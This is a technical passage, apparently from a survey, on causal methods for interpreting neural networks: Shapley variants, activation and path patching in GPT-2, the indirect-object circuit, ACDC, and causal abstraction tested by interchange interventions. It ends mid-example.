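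The researchers replaced each of the three numbers in turn with noise centered on zero, in one million test sequences. Replacing the first number changed 1,956 predictions, replacing the second changed 9, and replacing the third changed none. The average error was also the same to five decimal places with and without the third number. The network had not learned to use the third number, even though it was informative in the data.

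This is good evidence about the third number because it comes from intervening on the trained network, but it is less informative about the other two. Even intervening on the first number changed only about 0.2% of predictions, presumably because either of the first two was usually enough to determine the class. Occlusion likewise understates an input's effect when another input can substitute for it.

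For recurrent networks whose outputs become later inputs, Chattopadhyay and colleagues run the network forward from the intervention on every training sequence and compute the averages and covariances from those runs. They applied this method to flight recordings, including one of a landing on a slippery runway where the pilot could not brake in time. Four measurements from the preceding seven seconds stood out in the scores for the aircraft's sideways acceleration a minute after touchdown, which agreed with the flight data report. The scores for a normal landing showed no particular pattern.

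### Estimating effects from recorded inputs and outputs

The Taylor estimate requires differentiating the network. Khademi and Honavar (2020), in *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, proposed a version for any model, using only a record of inputs and outputs. They treat each input in turn as a medical statistician would treat a drug whose patients were not assigned at random:

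1. They weight the examples so that the chosen input is, as nearly as possible, unrelated to the other inputs.
2. They fit a model of the output to the weighted examples and read off the chosen input's effect.
3. They set the effect to zero unless it is statistically significant at the 5% level.

Khademi and Honavar tried six ways of choosing the weights on what they describe as the same recurrent network, with 1,000 sequences. All six gave significant effects for all three informative numbers, and the estimates for the third ranged from 0.54 to 2.26. They count this as a success because the data were built so that those three numbers determine the class. But if the network is the same, the result for the third number is wrong, since replacing that number never changed a prediction.

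The likely reason is that the three numbers always move together. Estimating the third one's effect from records requires sequences in which it is close to −1 while the others are close to +1, and the data contain almost none, which no weighting can fix. The estimates were even less stable for a network that predicts the severity of Parkinson's disease from age, sex and 16 voice measurements. All six methods estimated the effect of age at between 15 and 17, but for one of five closely related measures of voice jitter, one method estimated about +23,800 and another about −4,800, both highly significant.

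Khademi and Honavar assume that the user can feed the model any input and observe its response. That user can set the third number in the input and rerun the model, without access to the weights or statistical adjustment. Estimating effects from records makes more sense for someone who has logs of a model's decisions but cannot query it.

### Inputs that depend on one another

Dependent inputs also pose a problem for Shapley values, in the choice of values to replace absent inputs. Conditional Shapley values draw these replacements from examples that match the present inputs, while interventional Shapley values draw them from the whole dataset.

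Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, compare the two with a function that ignores one of its inputs, f(x1, x2) = x1. Both inputs are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and in the data they are always equal. At the input (1, 1) the average outputs are:

| Inputs present | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
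| x2 only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The conditional Shapley values are 0.25 for each input, so x2 gets half the credit although the function never uses it. It gets this credit because an observer who knows x2 also knows x1. The interventional values are 0.5 for x1 and 0 for x2, because setting x2 does not change the output.

Lundberg and Lee's theory of SHAP called for the conditional version. Their software used the interventional one as an approximation, because it is easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was right all along, and that attempts to "improve" it make the explanation worse. They distinguish a feature of a real object from the number that someone feeds into the program. However the real features influence one another, an experimenter can change one number and leave the rest alone. (The experimenter may then run the network on combinations,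 such as x1 = 1 with x2 = 0, that never occur in the data, and on which nobody has checked its behaviour.)

They also ran numerical tests on linear models, where interventional scores came closer to the correct contributions than conditional ones did. This adds little to the argument, because they define an input's correct contribution as its weight times its distance from its average, which for a linear model is exactly the interventional Shapley value.

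In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) argue that an explanation should include causal relations in the world. In their example, a model receives season and temperature as inputs but uses only temperature to predict bicycle rentals. Interventional Shapley values therefore give season no credit. They give the same explanation for a 13 °C day in autumn as for one in winter, although 13 °C is cool for autumn and warm for winter.

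A causal Shapley value uses the average output under do(season = winter), where the intervention also changes temperature, as a real change of season would. In an invented example, the temperature averages 12 °C over the year, 5 °C in winter and 15 °C in autumn, and each degree adds 10 predicted rentals. The prediction on both days is then 10 rentals above average.

| Shapley values | Winter day: season, temperature | Autumn day: season, temperature |
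|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0, +10 | 0, +10 |
| Causal, averaged over both orders | −35, +45 | +15, −5 |
| Causal, season always first | −70, +80 | +30, −20 |

The last row gives the root cause full credit for its effect through temperature. Heskes and colleagues think the choice between the two causal versions may depend on context, but they point out a weakness in fixing the order. If a network computes "exactly one of x1 and x2 is true" and the inputs are independent, each input scores 1/4 when the output is true. Declaring that x1 comes before x2, even with a causal link of zero strength, changes the scores to 0 for x1 and 1/2 for x2.

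For the bicycle model, conditional Shapley values happen to equal the causal ones averaged over both orders. The two differ when the input the model uses causes the input it ignores. For example, if a model predicts hotel occupancy from season alone, conditional values still give temperature some credit because temperature is evidence of the season. Causal values give it none because heating the air does not change the season.

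Shapley Flow, which Wang, Wiens and Lundberg introduced in 2021, assigns credit to the arrows of a causal graph of the inputs rather than to the inputs themselves. On the winter day above, the arrow from season to temperature carries −70, the day's other influences on temperature carry +80, and the arrow from temperature to the prediction carries +10. Credits read at the arrow into the prediction give the interventional answer, and credits read at the sources give the root-cause answer, so the user doesn't have to choose between them in advance.

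Interventional and causal Shapley values measure different things. An auditor who wants to know whether a network uses a protected attribute needs the interventional version, because an input the network doesn't use can still have a large causal score. The causal version shows how predictions would respond to a change in the world, but it requires a correct causal graph of the inputs, which can't be obtained from the network. The debate continues, and *cc-Shapley* (2026) asserts in its subtitle that measuring the importance of several features together "Needs Causal Context".

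### What an input adds of its own

Even a causal score for temperature combines the influence of the season, which temperature passes on, with the influence of that day's weather. *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (Saha, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) separates the two. It compares the inputs to runners in a relay race. If runner A hands over the baton late and runner B falls further behind, B's intrinsic contribution is only the delay that B added.

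To calculate an input's intrinsic causal contribution, one first writes every input as a function of its causes and its own noise term. Substituting these functions into one another expresses every input, and hence the network's output, in terms of the noise alone. The contribution is the share of the output's variance that the input's own noise accounts for, averaged over the possible orders of adding the noise terms. If season explains 60% of the variance in temperature, season scores 0.6 and temperature 0.4, although the bicycle model uses only temperature. When the inputs are independent, the scores come directly from Sobol' indices, a standard measure of how much of the variance in a model's output each input or group of inputs produces.

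The scores describe a whole dataset rather than one prediction. In tests on three datasets, Saha and colleagues kept the highest-scoring inputs, set the others to zero and measured how much the output changed. A smaller change counted as better. Their method tied with all but one of the other methods on synthetic data, and it beat the best alternative by about 7% on car fuel consumption and about 6% on criminal-justice records. These margins are small, and setting inputs to zero ignores the dependencies that the method is meant to account for. The method also needs the causal graph of the inputs and assumes that the inputs have no hidden common causes.

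### Actual causes of a single prediction

A rejected applicant may want to know which facts led to the rejection, rather than a score for each. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, apply Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of an actual cause. A set of inputs is an actual cause of a prediction if changing them would change the prediction, possibly with some other inputs held at their actual values, and if no smaller part of the set would be enough.

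In their example, a network rates a loan applicant's risk of default at 0.66, where 0.5 or above counts as high. The applicant has a high income, high expenses, a negative cashflow, no guarantor and no unsecured exposure. Removing the high expenses lowers the risk to 0.41, so high expenses are an actual cause. Removing only the negative cashflow leaves the risk high, because the causal model then switches unsecured exposure on for this applicant. If unsecured exposure is kept off, the risk falls below 0.5, so negative cashflow is also a cause. As with the path effects in Pearl's examples, this second cause appears only when the experimenter holds another variable fixed.

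The number of combinations to check grows exponentially. Strobel and colleagues calculate upper and lower bounds on the network's output for many combinations at once, and discard every group whose bounds show that the prediction can't change. The search provably finds all the minimal causes. It finished every run within 180 seconds on graphs of up to 28 yes-or-no variables, whereas checking the combinations one by one did so only up to 20. More than two-thirds of the completed runs had several minimal causes, so an explanation with just one often leaves out others.

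They also studied a network that flags households in the US food-assistance programme for a review of their benefits. Treating the inputs as independent raised the median number of causes from 23 to 50, and 14.9% of the causes found this way were spurious according to the causal model. That model came from the programme's regulations, so many of its links follow from rules rather than guesswork, but the sample seems to have been only 11 households. Even with the causal model, the median of 23 causes is a lot for a caseworker to read.

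### A graph without hidden neurons

Some of these methods add arrows between the inputs, but none represents hidden neurons as nodes. Saha and colleagues state that they consider only the neurons in the first and last layers. Strobel and colleagues pass their bounds through every layer, but only to speed up the search, and a hidden neuron can never appear among the causes. None of the methods can find the opposing effects through h1 and h2 in the two-path network.

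## Causal graphs of concepts and components inside the network

To find opposing effects like those through h1 and h2, a method has to keep hidden variables as nodes and intervene on them. Harradon and colleagues wanted these nodes to be concepts that people recognise, such as a pedestrian's head, rather than individual neurons.

### Concepts learned from activations

Harradon and colleagues obtained their concepts from autoencoders, which are networks that compress an input into a simpler code and then reconstruct the input from it. They trained three or four autoencoders for each image classifier, at evenly spaced layers. Each code consists of several feature images, each showing where a concept is active in the picture.

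Training minimised a weighted sum of three losses:

- **Shallow loss:** the absolute difference between the original activations and the reconstructed ones.
- **Deep loss:** the change in the classifier's output probabilities when the reconstructed activations replace the originals.
- **Interpretability loss:** a penalty on codes that are active in many places or patchy, which favours concepts that cover a few connected areas.

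The deep loss had far more weight than the shallow loss, so an autoencoder could distort the activations somewhat as long as the classification stayed the same. This allowed more readable concepts. Harradon and colleagues chose the weights by inspecting the results and adjusting them by factors of ten until the output seemed reasonable.

They intervened on the codes because setting an activation directly can create a combination that no image would produce, whereas they expected the decoder to preserve the usual correlations. In each run they set each active feature image to zero with probability 0.1, then recorded whether each feature image's average value was high or low. They fitted these records with a Bayesian network, which is a causal graph with a table of conditional probabilities for each node. Every concept depends on all the concepts in the previous autoencoder, so the experiments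 determined the strengths of the arrows but not where they go.

The effect of setting concept Xi to the value xi on an outcome xj is

Effect(xi → xj) = P(xj | do(xi), Z′) − P(xj | Z′)

where Z′ is the available evidence that is not downstream of Xi. The expected causal effect averages this over the possible values of Xi, weighted by their probability given all the evidence Z:

Σ P(Xi = xi | Z) × Effect(xi → xj)

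Suppose a "head" concept is on in half of all images, and the network outputs "pedestrian" with probability 0.9 when the concept is on and 0.1 when it is off. The overall probability is 0.5, so switching the concept on has an effect of +0.4 and switching it off has an effect of −0.4. Without knowing the output, we expect an effect of zero, because the two cancel. If we know the output was "pedestrian", the concept was on with probability 0.9, and the expected effect is 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.32.

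Harradon and colleagues applied the method to one bird classifier and two pedestrian classifiers. In the paper's only table of effects, the strongest concept in the larger pedestrian network had an expected effect of 0.175. A concept that seemed to represent a person's outline scored 0.097, and one that seemed to represent feet scored 0.0007. They did not check the fitted graph against new interventions on the network or compare it with any input attribution method, so their work shows that one can build a concept-level graph but not how accurate it is.

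### Direct and indirect effects in a language model

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) used the network's components as nodes. They studied gender bias in GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 is a transformer, the design behind most later language models. A transformer keeps a vector of numbers for each token and updates it layer by layer. Attention heads move information between tokens' vectors, and small feedforward networks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each vector separately.

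In one example from Vig and colleagues, the prompt is "The nurse said that", and the bias measure is the probability of "he" as the next word divided by the probability of "she". The model gave "he" 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. They define the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

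They then split this effect at a chosen neuron or head, the mediator, using Pearl's natural effects:

- For the direct effect, they change "nurse" to "man" but hold the mediator at its value for "nurse".
- For the indirect effect, they leave "nurse" in the prompt but give the mediator its value for "man".

The neuron experiments used 169 professions in 17 sentence templates. The average total effect was 112 in the small version of GPT-2 and 0.12 in the same network with random weights, so the bias came from training. The attention-head experiments used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". They compared the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming" before and after changing "she" to "he".

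Intervening on a small share of the components was enough to produce the full indirect effect. In small GPT-2, 10 of the 144 heads matched the effect of all of them, and the first six heads selected were in two middle layers. About 4% of the neurons matched the effect of all neurons. Many of the remaining components reduced the effect, so some of their influence cancels out, as in the two-path network.

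Testing neurons one at a time can greatly understate their joint effect. For attention heads, the sum of the separate effects was within about 11% of the joint effect, but for neurons in small GPT-2 the sum was 4.0 and the joint effect was 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons act synergistically. Some of the gap may come from the measure, because ratios multiply. If 100 neurons each raised the ratio by 4%, their separate effects would add up to 4, but together they would raise it about fiftyfold, an effect of about 49. Vig and colleagues report that their results held under other measures of bias.

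### Patching a component and patching a path

Measuring an indirect effect in this way is a case of activation patching. The general procedure is as follows:

1. Run the network on the original prompt and record the output.
2. Run it on a second prompt that differs in the respect under study, and record the component's activation.
3. Run the original prompt again with that activation in place of the component's own, and recompute everything downstream.
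4. Compare the outputs of the first and third runs.

The result covers every route from the component to the output. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to measure the effect of a sending head on a chosen receiver without going through other heads:

1. Run both prompts and store all the activations.
2. Run the original prompt with the sender set to its value from the second prompt and every other head frozen at its original value.
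3. Record the value that the receiver would take in this run.
4. Run the original prompt once more, changing only the receiver to that value, and let everything after it respond normally.
5. Compare the output with the original output.

To see the difference, let h = x, g = 2h and y = h + g. Raising x from 1 to 2 raises y from 3 to 6. Patching h from 1 to 2 also raises y to 6, because g is recomputed. Path patching from h directly to y keeps g at 2, so y rises only to 4. The direct route accounts for 1 of the 3 units of increase, and the route through g accounts for the other 2. In a transformer, Wang and colleagues recompute the MLPs at step 2, so a "direct" path between two heads can still pass through MLPs.

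Both operations measure only the effects of what differs between the two prompts. If both prompts mention a nurse, patching can't show which components detect nurses. Some researchers also make the same swap, called an interchange intervention, in a proposed algorithm and compare the result with that of the patch. The next section covers this comparison.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching to study how small GPT-2 completes a prompt about two people, one of whom is named twice. If Mary and John go to a store and the prompt ends with "John gave a drink to", the correct answer is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple algorithm would find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. The model gave the correct name a higher score (logit) than the repeated name in 99.3% of 100,000 examples, and the average difference across all examples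 was 3.56.

For the second prompt they replaced the names with three unrelated ones, which preserved the grammar but removed the repetition. They then worked backwards from the output. Patching the path from each head to the output showed that three heads in the late layers strongly favoured the correct name. Wang and colleagues next looked for heads that influence where those three attend, and then for heads that feed information to these. They ended up with 26 heads in seven classes:

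| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to the correct name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers away from the repeated name (the subject, S) |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Detect that a name has occurred before |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the repetition by another route |
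| Previous token | 2 | Supply the induction heads with information about the preceding token |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over if the name movers are removed |

They also tested some of these roles separately. To check that name movers copy names, they calculated what each would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

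To test the whole circuit, the researchers replaced the activations of all other heads with averages from the prompts with unrelated names. The circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference, a gap of 0.46. A reduced circuit with half as many heads did better by this measure of faithfulness, with a gap of 0.1. It had no negative or backup name movers and only some of the induction and duplicate token heads.

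Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. When they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, the 26-head circuit stayed close to the model, but the reduced circuit did not. They then searched for the worst cases and found sets of heads whose removal made the 26-head circuit and the model differ by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The reduced circuit did about as badly here. The larger circuit is thus a better account, but it still leaves out something the model can use.

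The circuit helped to predict errors. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, then repeating the correct name too should cause errors. Repeating it in an added sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", raised how often the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%. Adding a sentence about the other person instead lowered the rate to 0.4%, so the extra length was not the cause. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

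The account also covers only attention heads and leaves the MLPs running. When Wang and colleagues removed all MLPs after the first layer, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so the model favoured the wrong name. The circuit therefore depends on these MLPs, but the account does not explain what they contribute.

Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly so that its findings can be compared with earlier work on the circuit. But because the circuit is well known, an AI system that appears to discover it may only be recalling it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 recites the main classes of heads.

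### Automated circuit search

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated the patching experiments with an algorithm called ACDC. The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards through the graph. At each node, it replaces the signal on one incoming edge at a time with the signal from a second prompt. If this moves the output distribution away from the original by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes the edge. The remaining edges form the circuit.

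One test of ACDC used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where small GPT-2 assigns higher probability to completions above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and these edges covered all five types of component in the earlier circuit. However, matching a hand-made circuit is an imperfect standard because such a circuit can be incomplete.

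Conmy and colleagues also tested ACDC on two tiny transformers built to run a known algorithm. ACDC did poorly on both when it replaced activations with those from other inputs, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. The results also depended on the output measure and, in one case, on the order in which ACDC tested the edges.

ACDC is slow in large models because it tests edges one by one, so researchers have largely replaced it with methods that use gradients to estimate the effects of many edges at once. A later section covers these methods. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an overview of the field, still uses ACDC to introduce automated search.

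### Two comparisons with saliency maps

None of the studies above compared a graph with input scores. Ahmad, Bereux and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, did so for image classifiers. Their method builds a graph for each class by intervening on connections:

1. Starting at the output for a class, it cuts the connection from each unit in the layer before and measures the change in the class score over many images.
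2. It keeps the units whose removal lowers the score by a statistically significant amount. Units whose removal raises the score count as noise.
3. It moves back one layer, cuts each unit's connections to the units it has kept, and repeats the test.

In convolutional layers, the connections are filters, small grids of weights that the network slides across an image. When Ahmad and colleagues weakened connections by varying amounts instead of cutting them, 98% to 100% of the nodes appeared in every run.

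To compare the graph with attribution methods, they combined the responses of the selected units in one layer into a heatmap. They then measured how much each method's heatmap changed when they added noise to the image, and how far the class probability fell when they blanked out the highest-scoring patches. The graph's heatmaps changed the least under noise. On the patch test, for a digit classifier and a small photograph classifier, the graph's heatmaps did about as well as excitation backpropagation and better than the other attribution methods, which included integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE.

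This comparison evaluates the heatmaps, which no longer contain the arrows between hidden units. Stability is also a weak criterion by itself, because a heatmap that never changed would get a perfect score.

Disabling fewer than 20% of the most important units for a class sharply reduced accuracy on that class in four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Disabling an equal number of random units would show how much of the drop depends on which units are disabled. Disabling connections that the method had marked as irrelevant could correct wrong predictions without retraining. Keeping the hidden nodes therefore has a practical advantage over a heatmap of pixels, which does not identify any connections to disable.

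*Neural Networks Decoded* (Diallo, Belle and Patras, 2024) introduces TRACER, which also produces both a graph and input scores. TRACER replaces parts of the input with a baseline value and records the activations in every layer. It then merges neighbouring layers whose activations are very similar and draws an arrow between groups of layers that are adjacent or similar. For one handwritten digit, it reduced eight layers of a classifier to a chain of four nodes.

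TRACER changes the input and measures the effect on each layer, but it never sets a hidden activation. It draws the arrows between groups based on layer order and similarity, which don't show what one group contributes to the next. The graph is closer to a condensed diagram of the architecture than to the circuits above.

Diallo and colleagues compared TRACER with four attribution methods on handwritten digits. They randomly altered the regions each method marked as important and counted how often the prediction changed. The rate was 96.0% for TRACER, 91.7% for SHAP, 84.7% for layer-wise relevance propagation (which passes credit backwards through the network), 39.5% for LIME and 18.9% for Grad-CAM, a gradient-based heatmap. These scores concern regions of the input, so they are not evidence about the graph. They also don't correct for the size of the marked region, and altering a larger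 region is more likely to change the prediction.

A better test of the graph was to use it to shrink the classifier. The smallest version took up 0.27 megabytes instead of 46.8, and its accuracy fell only from 99.64% to 99.48%. The merged layers therefore did contain a lot of redundancy, though this is not surprising, because AlexNet was designed for a thousand classes of photographs and here only had to tell ten digits apart.

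### What a component represents

The patching studies showed that researchers can measure the effects of individual parts of a trained network, and that for some behaviours a small share of the parts accounts for most of the measured effect. Locating an effect does not show what the component represents. A neuron that mediates the effect of changing "nurse" to "man" may represent gender, but it may also respond to the difference between a profession and a general word for a person, since the swap changes both. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs are not meant to provide interpretable concepts. Harradon and colleagues did look for such concepts, but named them by inspecting images with similar feature maps.

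Wang and colleagues went further with the four S-inhibition heads. Path patching had shown that these heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name, but they could do so by passing on the name itself or its position in the sentence. The researchers constructed prompts that changed the two kinds of information separately, and patched the heads' outputs from those prompts into the original run. The table gives the resulting logit differences, where a positive number favours the correct name:

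| Information about the name | Original position | Swapped position |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Swapped | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Swapping the position alone made the model prefer the wrong name, whereas swapping the name alone only halved its preference for the right one. The S-inhibition heads therefore pass on both kinds of information, and position matters more. The position signal seems to encode the relative position of the name's two occurrences, because the logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57, when the patched outputs came from sentences with a longer opening. Wang and colleagues did not fully work out what the two signals encode, and did not understand why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do.

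## Testing whether a network implements a simpler algorithm

Wang and colleagues had to guess what information the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 pass on, then build special prompts to check the guess. Causal abstraction generalizes this procedure. The researcher writes the guess as a small causal model, called the high-level model, and specifies an alignment, which states which of the network's activations stand for each variable in that model. They then make matching interventions in the high-level model and in the network. If the results match for every intervention, the high-level model is a correct simplification of the network.

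### Swapping a partial sum

Suppose that a network has learned to add three numbers, x, y and z. One hypothesis is that it first computes x + y, holds the result at some location L1 among its activations, and then adds z. The high-level model has one intermediate variable:

s = x + y, output = s + z

An interchange intervention tests whether L1 plays the part of s. It needs two inputs, a base and a source:

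1. Run the network on the source (4, 5, 6) and record the activations at L1.
2. Run it on the base (1, 2, 3) with those activations at L1, and recompute everything downstream.
3. Make the same swap in the high-level model. The source gives s = 9, and the base still supplies z = 3, so the model predicts 12.

Without the swap the output would be 6. Other hypotheses about L1 predict other outputs:

| What the output takes from L1 | Output after the swap |
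|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |
| x only | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| y only | 1 + 5 + 3 = 9 |
| x + y | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| x + y + z | 15 |

An output of 12 rules out the other rows. An output of 9 would not show whether L1 carries x or y. A second source such as (4, 2, 6) would distinguish them, because the expected output is 9 if L1 carries x and 6 if it carries y.

L1 may still contain information about z, perhaps enough to work out z from its activations. But if every swap gives the predicted result, the rest of the network doesn't use that information.

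The test also cannot establish whether L1 stores the sum of x and y or stores the two numbers separately. If it stores them separately and a later layer adds them, swapping all of L1 would carry over both numbers and again give 12. Distinguishing these cases requires swapping only part of L1, which requires a way to divide it.

### When one causal model simplifies another

The theory behind this test is older than its use on language models. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues trace the basic idea back at least to work by Iwasaki and Simon in 1994. Chalupka and colleagues applied causal abstraction to neural networks in 2015 and to weather patterns in 2016, grouping many small variables into a few large ones. Rubenstein and colleagues (2017) defined an exact transformation between two causal models. It requires a function τ that translates the states of the detailed model N into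 states of the simpler model H, and a function ω that translates interventions, such that

τ(state of N after intervention i) = state of H after intervention ω(i)

Intervening on the network and then translating the result into the simple model's terms gives the same answer as translating the intervention first and then making it in the simple model. Assembly code is related to computer hardware in this way, since it leaves out the individual bits but predicts exactly what the machine will do.

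Constructive abstraction, which Beckers and Halpern introduced in 2019, adds a condition on how τ is built. Each high-level variable has its own group of network variables, which doesn't overlap with the others, and its own function that maps the group's activations to the high-level variable's value. Any remaining network variables are ignored. Beckers and Halpern give examples of exact transformations that do not meet this condition.

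The translation is usually obvious for inputs and outputs, but for an intermediate variable such as s, nobody knows in advance which activations encode the number 9. Interchange interventions avoid this problem by copying activations that the network produced when x + y was 9.

Geiger and colleagues prove that every alignment amounts to three operations: marginalising variables, as with the hidden neurons of the two-path network; merging a group of variables into one; and merging values, which treats different values of a variable as the same. They illustrate merging values with a bird trained to peck at anything red. Saying that a crimson target caused the peck suggests that a scarlet one would not have, so the better causal model merges all the reds into one value.

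Their worked example is a network that computes the larger of two positive numbers:

a = ReLU(x1 − x2), b = ReLU(x2 − x1), c = ReLU(x1 + x2), output = ½(a + b + c)

At (5, 3), for example, a is 2, b is 0, c is 8 and the output is 5. The simplification goes as follows:

1. Marginalise c, so that the output becomes ½(a + b + x1 + x2).
2. Merge a and b into one variable p, whose value is the pair (a, b).
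3. Merge the values of p into two: p = 1 if x1 is at least as large as x2, and p = 0 otherwise. The output is then x1 if p = 1 and x2 if p = 0.

The resulting algorithm is easy to read and gives the right answer for every input. Geiger and colleagues present it as a constructive abstraction of the network, but it fails an interchange intervention. On the source input (1, 3), a is 0 and b is 2, so p = 0. If we put these values of a and b into the run on (5, 3), the network still outputs ½(0 + 2 + 8) = 5, but the algorithm predicts x2, which is 3. The network uses the size of the gap between the inputs, not which one is larger. An algorithm with the variable g = |x1 − x2| and the output ½(g + x1 + x2) passes every such swap.

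The third step therefore merged values that affect the output differently. In the same paper, Geiger and colleagues show that the three operations do not always produce a valid abstraction. An algorithm can give the right output for every input and still misdescribe the mechanism, and only an intervention on the intermediate variable reveals the error.

### How close is close enough

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of tested interchange interventions on which the network and the high-level model agree. An IIA of 100% over all inputs, for swaps of all the intermediate variables, means that the two agree on every such intervention.

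Geiger and colleagues treat IIA as one of many possible measures of approximate abstraction. Defining such a measure means choosing how to score the similarity of two results, how often each intervention should occur in the test, and how to summarise the scores. IIA scores a match as 1 and a mismatch as 0 and takes the average. Beckers and colleagues proposed using the largest distance instead, so one bad failure is enough to give the high-level model a poor score. A single failure affects an average less, but the average depends on the mix of inputs.

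### Logical inference over quantified sentences

Geiger and others began applying the theory to language networks in 2020. A 2021 study used the Multiply Quantified Natural Language Inference dataset, a difficult test of logic. Each example has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the task is to say whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For instance, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". A program generated the sentences from templates with quantifiers, negation, adjectives and adverbs.

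The program that labels the examples works from the bottom of a tree to the top. It compares matching words in the two sentences, combines the results into a relation between matching phrases, and continues until it has the relation between the whole sentences. The researchers used this tree as the high-level model and chose the hardest split of the data, where the training set contains only the minimum a simple symbolic model would need to solve the test set perfectly.

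The experiment compared BERT, a 12-layer transformer that had already learned from a large body of text, with a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the sentence in both directions and started from random weights. After training on the task, both got over 99% of the training examples right, but on the test set BERT scored 88.5% and the BiLSTM 46.3%. Without its earlier training, BERT reached only about 49%. The best previous result, about 80%, came from a network with the tree built into its architecture, so BERT's higher score raised the question of whether it had learned something like the tree.

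The researchers tested 13 of the tree's variables separately, each with a reduced model in which that variable was the only intermediate step. One variable is the relation between the object noun phrases of the two sentences. Suppose the base premise is "every baker sells some fresh bread" and the hypothesis is "every baker sells some bread". The premise entails the hypothesis, because fresh bread is a kind of bread. If we swap in the relation from a source whose objects are "book" and "silly book", where the premise has the more general phrase, the answer should change to "neutral".

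For each variable, the researchers searched dozens of locations in the network, each defined by a layer and a token position. They sampled 1,000 examples and ran the swap for all one million ordered pairs at every location, counting only examples the network classified correctly.

Their measure of success was stricter than IIA. They linked two examples if the swap gave the predicted answer in both directions, then looked for the largest subset in which every example was linked to every other. On such a subset, the reduced model is an exact abstraction of the network. At least one swap in the subset also had to change the high-level model's answer so that a location with no effect on the output could not pass. The table shows the size of the largest subset at the best location, as a percentage of the 1,000 examples.

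| Relation between the two sentences' | BiLSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Object noun phrases | 0.7 | 38.3 |
| Negations | 0.7 | 21.4 |
| Object adjectives | 0.9 | 14.1 |
| Subject quantifiers | 0.7 | 13.1 |
| Predicates, including negation | 0.9 | 11.8 |
| Verbs | 0.4 | 11.4 |
| Verb phrases | 0.4 | 11.4 |
| Object nouns | 0.7 | 8.8 |
| Adverbs | 1.4 | 7.9 |
| Object quantifiers | 0.9 | 7.3 |
| Subject noun phrases | 1.0 | 6.7 |
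| Subject adjectives | 2.5 | 6.7 |
| Subject nouns | 1.2 | 5.5 |

The best result was for the object noun phrases, at the position of the premise's object adjective in BERT's fourth layer. The researchers found 383 examples there whose roughly 146,000 ordered pairs all behaved as predicted. The BiLSTM had no comparable subset for any variable, so the test distinguishes the network that generalised from the one that did not.

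The success was only partial. Even for the best variable, the subset left out 617 of the 1,000 examples, and for most variables it left out nearly nine in ten. Only one swap in a subset had to change the predicted answer, and for many of the others the right result may have been no change. Each variable also had its own test, with its own best location and subset of examples, so the results don't show that BERT computes several of these relations on the same example or that it combines them as the tree does.

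The researchers also varied the hypothesis about the object noun phrases, whose relation depends on an adjective and a noun from each sentence. They tried leaving out one or two of these four words, or adding another word from the sentences. None of the 22 alternatives did better than the original hypothesis's 38.3%, and some fell to around 9% to 16%. But adding the premise's subject noun gave a subset of 37.2%, and adding the premise's verb gave 35.6%. These results are so close that the experiment provides little basis for choosing the original hypothesis over these two alternatives.

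### Learning the alignment

The 2021 search looked only at whole vectors, each belonging to one token at one layer. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) points out two weaknesses of this approach. There are too many possible alignments to try one by one, and a high-level variable may not have neurons of its own, because several variables can be spread over the same neurons.

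They illustrate the second weakness with a tiny network that computes "p and q", with 1 for true and 0 for false:

h1 = 0.94p − 0.34q
h2 = 0.34p + 0.94q
output = h1 + h2 − 1.8

The answer is "true" if the output is above zero, which happens only when both inputs are 1. The numbers 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20°, so the hidden layer is the input rotated by 20°.

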